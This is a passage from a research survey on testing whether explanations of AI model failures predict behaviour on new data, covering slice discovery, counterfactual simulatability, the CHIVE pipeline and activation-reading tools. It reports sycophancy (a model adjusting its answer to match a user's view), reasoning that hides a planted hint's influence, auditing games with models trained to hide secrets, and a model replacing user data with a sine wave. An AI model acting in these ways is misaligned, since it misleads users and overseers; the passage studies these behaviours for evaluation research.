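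*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that this adjustment becomes fragile when almost all explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimated that 97% of the human-written explanations in one dataset leaked, so the remaining 3% would determine half the score. Mills and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the predictor explanations only for earlier questions, not for the question it is tested on.

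Test inputs can be too close to the originals or too far from them. If the engineer only rewords the mistakes she started from, she learns little about negation in general. Mayne and colleagues object to changing one feature at a time because this can't show whether an explanation captures how features interact. Inputs that are too far away require information the explanation doesn't contain. For example, a model's explanation of why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea might compare their weights. To predict the model's answer on whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, someone would also need to know what weight it assigns to the bill. Mayne and colleagues address this by using real records that differ from the original in at most two features, which also avoids the incoherent inputs that random edits can produce. The engineer could add a separate set of questions from a new source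 to see how far her explanation extends.

Some predictors score well without the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how other models would classify texts. Half of the test cases were errors by the explained model, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the class names scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the errors without seeing an explanation or any example of the model's behaviour. Adding explanations generally raised scores only a little.

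Poché and colleagues also tested the common fix of replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the predictor has to learn from the explanations. With these labels, a dummy explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for beat every real explanation method. They recommend including such a dummy as a baseline, using several predictors, choosing tasks that the predictors can't easily solve on their own, and over-sampling the model's errors.

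Over-sampling errors inflates precision. If the engineer tested her rule on the 500 errors and a random 500 of the successes, its precision would rise from 25% to about 86%, because she would have left out most of the successes. She would need to weight the successes back to their original share before reporting precision, but recall and AUROC don't need this correction.

A weak predictor may not benefit even from a good explanation. Mills and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4 explanations they knew to be true and confirming that its predictions improved. Without such a check, a lack of improvement could be due to the predictor rather than the explanation. Baseline accuracy close to 100% also leaves little room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest possible gain.

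Vague explanations can fit almost any result. If the engineer had concluded that the model "struggles with complex questions", she could call a question complex whenever the model got it wrong. Lee and colleagues want researchers to commit to a specific quantity that could turn out differently. The engineer could ask two people to sort the questions by complexity before anyone sees the model's answers. If they often disagree, the explanation isn't ready to test.

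Karvonen and colleagues made their claims precise by stating that an edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15, and excluded the unclear cases in between. The false claims came from ideas that the investigating model had selected as promising enough to test, so a predictor that rated every plausible claim as true would do badly.

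Trying many explanations and reporting only one is also misleading. If the engineer independently tests 20 false explanations, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. She should report all 20 and use new questions to retest any that pass. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) includes a ledger that marks every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. The researchers also set aside some training runs for a later replication without looking at their results.

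Finally, there may be too few errors to estimate the error rate precisely. Suppose the engineer has only 20 negation questions and the model gets all of them right. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval would give an error rate of 0% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. The Wilson interval for 0 errors in 20 questions runs from 0% to 16%. For 5 errors in 20, it runs from 11% to 47%, compared with 22% to 28% for 200 errors in 800.

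Even these intervals are too narrow if the questions are related. Ten rewordings of one question give less information than ten separate questions, because the model may get all of them right or all of them wrong. Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods that account for such clusters. The engineer can also find more errors for the same effort by choosing her questions deliberately. She marked 10,000 answers to find 200 errors on negation, but she could have found about as many by marking 800 answers to negation questions, plus a smaller sample of the rest for comparison.

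## Do descriptions of where a model fails hold up on new data?

An engineer who reads a few dozen mistakes may notice a pattern, such as that many involve negation. But a model tested on 100,000 photographs can make thousands of errors, and the photographs often have no labels beyond the name of the object. Slice discovery methods search these errors for groups, called slices, whose members have something in common. A person or a program then describes each slice in words.

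### How slice discovery works

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method with three steps. The first step embeds each input, turning it into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a network that embeds pictures and text together, so a photograph of a snowy street ends up near the phrase "snowy street".

Next, Domino clusters the inputs. Clustering by appearance alone would mix errors with successes, so Domino also takes account of the right answers and the model's outputs. It assumes that each input i comes from one of several hidden groups j, and that each group has its own typical embedding, mix of right answers and mix of outputs. The software adjusts the groups to make this sum as large as possible:

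Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding, yᵢ the right answer and ŷᵢ the model's output. If γ were 0, Domino would group pictures only by appearance. With a higher γ, the pictures in a group are more likely to share one type of error, such as a classifier reporting birds in empty skies, even if they look less alike. Domino keeps the groups in which the outputs and the right answers differ most.

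To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For a group of trains at night, subtracting the average for trains should leave mostly the part that represents darkness. Domino then searches thousands of phrases for the one that best matches what is left.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 cases where they already knew a group that the model did badly on, usually because they had set up the failure themselves. They fitted Domino on one set of inputs and applied the resulting groups to another set from the same source. Domino found 36% of the known groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, its top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model did badly. Because the test used known weaknesses, it doesn't show how often Domino's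 descriptions are right when nobody knows the answer.

Barlow, a slightly older method from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021), uses a small decision tree instead of clustering inputs by appearance. The tree picks the visual features that best separate a model's errors from its successes, and a person looks at example images to work out what each feature is. The features come from a second network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise.

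For photographs of purses, the tree picked a feature that looked like a buckle. The model misclassified 31% of all purses and 42% of those where this feature was weak. The purses with a weak feature made up 64% of those misclassified, so the error rate was about 21% where the feature was strong. But Singla and colleagues found this rule, and measured its error rates, on the same images the model had been trained on. They wrote that their explanations were meant to guide engineers, not to predict failure. The two aims are hard to separate, because collecting more photographs of purses without buckles is only worthwhile if the model would keep misclassifying them.

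### Checking what people conclude from slices

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people's descriptions of slices are correct. They trained an object detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each object they took four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, which clusters the detector's activations together with its confidence, for a total of 40 slices. As a baseline, they added 20 sets of randomly chosen errors.

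Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of these sets, without knowing which method had produced them. For each one, they saw up to 20 photographs and described a group on which they thought the detector underperformed. Three students described each set, which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for photographs matching each description and calculated

Gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on photographs matching the description.

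They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap exceeded 20 points. They used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description, then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They scored only the 136 of 180 hypotheses for which they found at least 15 matching photographs.

Of the 136 descriptions that the researchers could check, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for the baseline of random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino, with standard errors of 7 to 8 points. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. Slice discovery can therefore help, but even with Domino about a quarter of these descriptions were wrong.

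These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers found the photographs. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first. For example, the detector found broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The main analysis allowed for this by using those 100 photographs, and not the whole class, as the comparison. Johnson and colleagues also tried two alternatives:

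| Source of the slices | Main analysis | Same matches, compared with the whole class | Matches closer to the description than to the object's name, compared with the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The methods ranked in the same order, and Domino beat the baseline significantly, each time. But the overall share of correct descriptions ranged from about a third to two-thirds, depending on a technical choice that most readers of a failure report would not know about.

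Small samples add more uncertainty. Suppose the detector really finds 80% of all giraffes and 60% of those matching a description, a gap of 20 points. With 40 matching photographs and 100 for comparison, the measured gap would usually fall between about 3 and 37 points. With 15 matching photographs, it could be negative. Some individual verdicts are therefore probably wrong, although the errors partly cancel out when the researchers compare methods.

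The study is also small, with one detector and 15 students. The 136 hypotheses aren't independent, since each student wrote several and several described the same slice. The standard errors therefore probably understate the true uncertainty. The matching photographs came from the same COCO test set as the slices, and Johnson and colleagues don't report removing photographs that the students had already seen. Any that remained would make the descriptions look more accurate, because the algorithms had selected them for containing errors.

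### Convincing slices and wrong conclusions

Researchers had often judged slice discovery methods by whether people could find a description that matched most of the photographs in a slice. Johnson and colleagues found that such a match barely predicts whether the description is correct. The correlation between correctness and the number of matching photographs was 0.06. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

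This can happen because these algorithms look for errors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of giraffes behind fences, the same as for giraffes in general. Among 300 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it would miss about 30, and an algorithm could fill a slice with 20 of them. Everyone would describe the slice as "giraffes behind fences", and all 20 photographs would match, but the description would be wrong about where the detector does worse. To find that out, someone has to look at the roughly 270 photographs in which the detector found the giraffe.

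People also drew different conclusions from the same slice. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices, and all three disagreed for 30%. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were. One person may draw a correct explanation from a slice and another a false one, so the test has to apply to the written description rather than the slice itself.

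### Descriptions written by software

When people disagree about what a slice shows, software can write the description instead. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used a model's confidence to divide images into easy and hard sets for that model. They clustered each set and looked for sentences that fitted a hard cluster better than the most similar easy one. They counted a sentence as a correct failure description if the model's average performance on images that fitted it was lower than its overall average by a set margin.

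Their baseline chose the sentences that best matched each hard cluster, without comparing it with an easy one. These sentences described the images best, but often didn't identify what made the images hard. Methods that compared the two clusters did better on some datasets, but no method was best on all of them. The researchers scored the sentences on the same images they had used to choose them, not on unseen data.

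It does, however, show how a description can fail in a new setting. The researchers took a model trained to label street scenes in clear daylight and ran it on three other collections of street scenes. Night, dusk and tunnels met the standard for a failure condition in all three. Fog and rain met it in two but not in the third, ACDC, even though several methods selected them there. ACDC consists of pictures taken in varied weather and light, which may have lowered the overall average that fog and rain had to fall below. "It fails in fog" could then be true in one collection and false in another even if the model handles fog equally well in both.

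*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test for language models. The method uses a language model to identify the skill each benchmark question requires, and sorts the skills into a tree from broad to narrow. It then picks out branches where the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen level. For example, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

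The researchers split each benchmark at random, using one part to find and describe weaknesses and the other to test the descriptions. A language model read each description and decided which of the unseen questions it covered. The baselines were TextDiff, which asks a language model how a sample of failures differs from a sample of successes, and QualEval, which sorts questions into a single list of skills. On both a mathematics benchmark and a set of real chatbot conversations, EvalTree's descriptions consistently identified the unseen questions on which the tested model did worst. Training data written to target these weaknesses also improved models more than data written for the subject in general.

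Zeng and colleagues then checked whether weak areas found on the mathematics benchmark held up on a different collection of college mathematics questions. The model generally did badly in the same areas. They got similar results when they moved from one collection of chatbot conversations to two others. However, the software assigned new questions to branches of the tree by comparing embeddings, without using the written descriptions, so these tests don't show whether someone who had only read the descriptions could have picked out the hard questions.

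### Can people use the descriptions?

A 2023 study taught people written descriptions of where GPT-3.5 fails, but this did not help them answer questions better with its help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They first identified school subjects and mathematical skills in which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. They then tested whether automatic methods could name these weak spots. Another language model scored each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect).

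The simplest method, which showed GPT-4o all the errors and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 depending on the model and dataset. The clustering method from the 2023 study averaged between 2.4 and 3.1. The researchers say a score of 3 often means the description leaves out something important. Like the test of Domino, this test measures whether a method recovers a known pattern, not whether its descriptions predict new errors.

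They then repeated the 2023 study with a different measure. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. The participants then read the descriptions from the 2023 study and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large. Some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice, since no comparison group answered them twice without reading the descriptions.

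The results also varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly cover. Even an accurate description can make someone's predictions worse if its scope is unclear.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses this problem when it writes the description. It pairs failures near the edge of a cluster with the most similar questions the model got right, and asks a language model to describe the failure using both. This also helps with the example of giraffes behind fences, because the description has to account for some successes. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose reasons why an object detector might fail, combines them with descriptions of image regions, and checks the candidates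 statistically.

Such checks matter more when a search covers more groups. With 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 9,920 ways to define a group by the presence or absence of up to three of them, and some of these groups will have high error rates by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a search of a long-document benchmark found a group with a 93% error rate. The questions in this group had few phrases naming entities, overlapped heavily in wording with the text, and did not have especially long contexts. The paper treats such groups as candidates that still need confirming, and warns that the combination isn't evidence that each property in it explains the errors.

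### Finding a failure and explaining it

A description can correctly predict that a model will make more errors on new photographs taken at night without identifying the cause. The cause could be any of the three that Eyuboglu and colleagues built into their test cases: night photographs were rare in training, the model learned a shortcut that works only by day, or people mislabelled more of the night photographs. Each cause needs a different remedy. Adding night photographs would help if they were rare in training, but would do little about mislabelling if the same people labelled the new ones in the same way.

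Telling such causes apart requires a prediction on which they differ. Eyuboglu and colleagues mention models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by using chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, as a cue. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without drains. That description could hold up in every new batch of X-rays from the same hospital even if the real cause were that untreated patients have smaller collapses, which are harder to see. But if the model relies on the drain, it should also raise false alarms for patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung, which there is no reason to expect if small collapses are the problem.

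The cause of a failure may lie outside the model. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The method identified "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication" as a weakness of GPT-4, which ranked below much smaller models in that area. The researchers read the conversations and found many toxic requests, where voters had tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The description would probably have predicted GPT-4's losses in future votes quite well. But a developer who took it as an explanation might have trained GPT-4 to communicate more ethically, and the model could then have lost even more votes.

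Some newer methods are designed to reveal more about the cause of a failure. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that predict concepts first and base their final prediction on them, like the knee X-ray system. It can therefore distinguish failures where the model got a concept wrong from those where it identified every concept correctly but the combination was rare in its training data. This is more informative than a description of the images alone, but it requires a reasonably complete list of concepts.

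*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) uses a language model to name the causes of another model's reasoning errors, such as "overlooking constraints". It then adds each suspected cause to problems that model had solved, removes it from problems that model had failed, and measures the effect on accuracy. This comes closer to testing a cause than counting errors in a slice does, but adding a constraint can also make a problem longer or harder in other ways. When Yang reran the method on small samples of the same problems, the lists of causes overlapped fairly well, but their ranking was much less stable. Yang didn't test whether the named causes predict which new problems the model will get wrong.

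## Do explanations of single failures predict the effect of changing the input?

Slice descriptions apply to groups of inputs, but many explanations are about a single output, such as Gemma's mistake with randomNum. These explanations also imply something about how the model will behave on counterfactual inputs, which are edited versions of the original input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this to test explanations written in ordinary language. It measures their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who reads an explanation can infer what the model will do on related inputs. Poché and colleagues contrast this with forward simulation, in which the predictor guesses the model's output for the original input, so an explanation that leaks the answer can pass.

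### Early tests

Chen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca. Its explanation was that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are right, but it gives readers a false idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

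They scored explanations on two measures. Simulation precision is the share of related questions on which readers' inferences match the model's answers. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation lets readers answer, so "humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork".

Readers can disagree about what an explanation implies. Suppose a model says that monkeys don't outlive humans because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Annotators disagreed about whether this implied an answer to whether turtles outlive sharks. The researchers therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation logically implied one, using their own general knowledge to fill gaps. They left out questions for which the explanation implied no answer.

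On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, simulation precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after answering, and was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations. As a check on the method, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

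Readers given the explanations reached a precision of 80%, but they might have done nearly as well without them. Chen and colleagues didn't measure precision without explanations, so their figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

Mills and colleagues did include a comparison without explanations in ALMANACS, their 2023 benchmark. Its questions cover 12 topics related to safety, such as power seeking and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The questions have no objectively right answer, because otherwise a predictor could do well just by knowing the subject. If the explained model's real probability of answering yes is y and GPT-4's estimate is p, the score is

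KL divergence = y × ln(y/p) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)).

A perfect estimate scores 0. Estimating 60% when the real figure is 80% scores about 0.09.

One study tested four kinds of explanation on two small language models. One was the model's own step-by-step rationale, and another was a similar question that it had answered quite differently. The other two were lists of the 25 words or word fragments that most influenced the answer, each according to a different highlighting method. Without explanations, the average score was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09 or 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so no method reliably helped.

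The researchers confirmed that GPT-4 could use a good explanation by replacing the language model being explained with a simple formula. Telling GPT-4 roughly how the formula worked improved the score from 0.54 to 0.30 (lower is better), and giving it the exact weights improved the score to 0.16. Ten human predictors answered a sample of the questions and also got no clear overall benefit from the four methods, although some explanations helped them on questions about hiring. The two language models being explained had 3 and 7 billion parameters and were weak even for 2023, which alone may have made their rationales poor.

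### Self-explanations of decisions about real records

Researchers have also tested self-explanations by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions that the hint changed its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say in a plain-language summary of their work that this test no longer works on the strongest models, because the hints rarely change their answers. Anthropic stopped using it with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

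Mayne and colleagues' own test doesn't depend on misleading the model. They asked 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families to choose between two options in cases from seven datasets, and to explain their choices. For example, a model might predict whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave, or decide which group of people a self-driving car should spare.

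For most of the datasets, the related inputs were other real records that differed from the original in at most two features. A patient in their forties with normal blood pressure might be paired with one who is older and has high blood pressure but is otherwise the same. The researchers also made sure that the correct answer varied within each set of related records. Five other models then predicted the explained model's decision on the related record, with and without its explanation.

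They call their measure normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors were right 74.0% of the time without its explanations and 81.4% with them. Its NSG, the net share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, is therefore 0.074 ÷ 0.260, or about 28%.

Every model's explanations helped on average. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, and the uplift before normalization was 4 to 11 percentage points. Very small models gave less useful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar test with both human and model predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

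Some of this gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they often predicted that a decision would change when it stayed the same. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the decision didn't change, and in 20% with explanations. Stronger predictors had less of this bias and gained less. Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 points and its NSG works out at 23%, while Qwen3-32B improved by 12 points and its NSG is 34%.

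Roughly nine-tenths of the gain also remained when the researchers replaced the model's own explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. Average NSG within each family was between 28% and 33% with these substitutes and between 30% and 36% with self-explanations. Both kinds of explanation probably mention sensible considerations, such as age in a case of suspected heart disease, which most capable models weigh in similar ways.

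The remaining advantage of 2 to 4 points was consistent across all five families. Mayne and colleagues interpret it as privileged self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. In their summary, they say the models might have this knowledge because they can observe their own reasoning or because they learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

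### When self-explanations mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the related decision wrong after reading it. This happened in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in about 6% to 9% for the large proprietary models they list. They count these cases whether or not the predictors were right before reading the explanation, so some were probably hard with or without it.

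In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The stated principle predicts the same choice in both cases, and the explanation didn't mention gender.

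Moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes predictions. For some models, the explanations of moral choices made the model's behavior harder to predict. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30% on them. But there was little sign that explanations generally hid social bias. In predictions of people's income, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation differed between the two records, but not when race, sex or age did.

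No one can perfectly predict a model that sometimes answers the same question differently, but this explains only part of the shortfall. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, while the real predictors reached 36%.

These scores cover all of a model's decisions, right and wrong, so they don't show how well a model explains its failures. Failures could be much harder to explain if they happen for reasons that nobody would think to mention.

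### How CHIVE finds and tests explanations

Unlike a patient record, a real conversation has no fixed list of features that could explain a decision, so someone has to come up with possible causes and then test them. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE to do this automatically, in four steps.

1. **Sample.** CHIVE runs the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
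2. **Screen.** An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which then stays fixed so that later measurements are comparable.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments, some of them to rule out rival explanations.
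4. **Verify.** A language model acting as judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. The researchers keep investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10.

This costs about $1.90 per investigation, excluding the cost of running the model under study. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story stayed a comedy when the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love". In another, a model that was converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, which suggests the behavior is specific to MATLAB.

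The researchers expect many of the written explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they score predictors only on the measured effects of the edits. Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims about these effects. A claim counts as true if the measured change is at least 50 percentage points and false if it is at most 15. The gap between these thresholds is useful because, with 30 responses before and after an edit, chance alone can easily shift the measured difference by 10 points.

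They also removed claims with vague causes, edits whose effects they couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

### Three tools that add nothing to the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools for interpreting a model's activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of active features, each with a short label such as a topic or a type of word.

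A predictor read the conversation, including the model's response, and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of the tools up to five times, choosing which parts of the conversation to examine. The AUROC scores for the claims about Gemma were:

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
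| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help Opus on claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B. They still didn't help when the researchers allowed more tool calls, showed more activations, restored the claims they had filtered out, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings.

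The predictors did use the tools' output. In an earlier run, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. One claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished text-generating models from others. The predictor lowered its probability for the claim from 50% to 25%, and the claim was false.

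In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%, but changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

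The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature the investigator had edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever included a statement that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs included one for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated information the predictor already had from the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by 0.001.

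The same autoencoder also made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

### Why the same tools work on implanted behaviours

Such tools have been more successful in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then see whether an investigator can find it. If the model has been trained to keep a word secret, for example, the investigator can look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation. One of them may be the secret word.

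This doesn't work for the randomNum mistake. The names "max" and "min" are in the prompt, so we would expect to find them in Gemma's activations. The predictor needs to know whether those names caused the mistake, and a list of active concepts doesn't provide that information. A tool's success in an auditing game is therefore weak evidence that it can explain failures nobody planted.

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas for people to test, a use that wouldn't require reliable outputs. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates when the cases were published. For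 every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tool is a useful source of ideas, but a language model could often make the same suggestions without it.

The predictors behind the negative result could only read activations, so the test excludes ablation and similar methods. It also doesn't cover tools that trace how one part of a network affects another, and those tools might be better at linking causes to behaviour.

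Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could achieve, since some effects may be unpredictable without making the edit. If the transcript already contained almost all the useful information, even a good tool would add little. The researchers partly addressed this possibility in a version of the test where Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first. When they kept only the claims that the transcript-only predictor was unsure about, the tools still didn't help.

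The test is also artificial, because anyone who can edit the prompt can run the edited version instead of predicting its effect. People most want these tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model misbehaved because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on checkable questions a bad sign for uncheckable ones, though the tools could perform differently on the two.

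### Training models to explain themselves better

Developers can train models to give explanations that better predict their behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They rewarded reasoning that helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a related input.

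In the first setting, the original prompt contained a planted hint, and the related input was the same question without it. If the reasoning left out the hint's influence, the model rewrote the reasoning to include it and was then trained on the new version. This improved the second model's accuracy by 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, for example, the share of hint-influenced answers it identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

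The training didn't stop models from following hints. In one example, a user asked whether it was unacceptable to eat her husband's last donut, and added that she thought it wasn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her both before and after training. But after training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view. A reader could now tell that the model would have answered differently if she hadn't given her opinion.

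In the second setting, the related inputs were similar questions without planted hints, such as one with "most" changed to "least". The gain was only 2 points, and on two of the four datasets it came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning.

The difference between 35 and 2 suggests that planted hints are an unusually easy case, because the reasoning only has to mention one conspicuous sentence. It doesn't mean that one model lost most of its skill on new questions, since Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings and used different accuracy measures. Even with hints, the improvement was uneven. One model's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect.

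Karvonen and colleagues used more varied training material. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no to tens of thousands of CHIVE claims about their own behaviour. Both improved on claims from new investigations, including some based on simulated risky scenarios unlike the training prompts. On these claims they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts. Both also got better at recognising the influence of planted hints, which the training data hadn't targeted. However, the larger model still tended to answer no. When a user's opinion had changed its answer, it recognised this in 11% of cases, up from none.

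The models could have improved by learning to consult their own internal states or just by learning how such models tend to behave. To find out which, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the claims about Llama. Each model predicted itself no better than the other model predicted it, so there was no evidence of privileged self-knowledge. They note that an earlier study, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find such an advantage with the same two models and planted hints. That advantage may be fragile, or with behaviours this varied it may appear only after more training.

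Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The researchers gave these explanations to five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The weakest predictors improved, but the strongest did worse than with the transcript alone. The trained models had learned to claim that specific edits would change their behaviour, and they did so confidently even when they were wrong. Strong predictors already did well from the transcript, so a wrong explanation was more likely to replace a correct prediction.

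### Why self-explanations helped in one study and not the other

It would be easy to conclude from these studies that a model's own explanations are more useful than readings of its activations. But Karvonen and colleagues also tested explanations from models without the extra training, and these gave no uplift on the CHIVE claims either. Qwen3-8B took part in both studies. Its explanations had an NSG of 29% in the first, yet didn't help at all in the second. (It reasoned before answering in the first study but not in the second.)

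The predictors' strength doesn't explain this either. Gemma-3-27B gained 11 points from self-explanations in the first study, whereas in the second, even the smaller Gemma-3-12B gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations. The two tests differ in several other ways:

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Chose between two answers | Wrote an open-ended response |
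| Why the researchers chose the case | It was in a standard dataset | The behaviour was unexpected |
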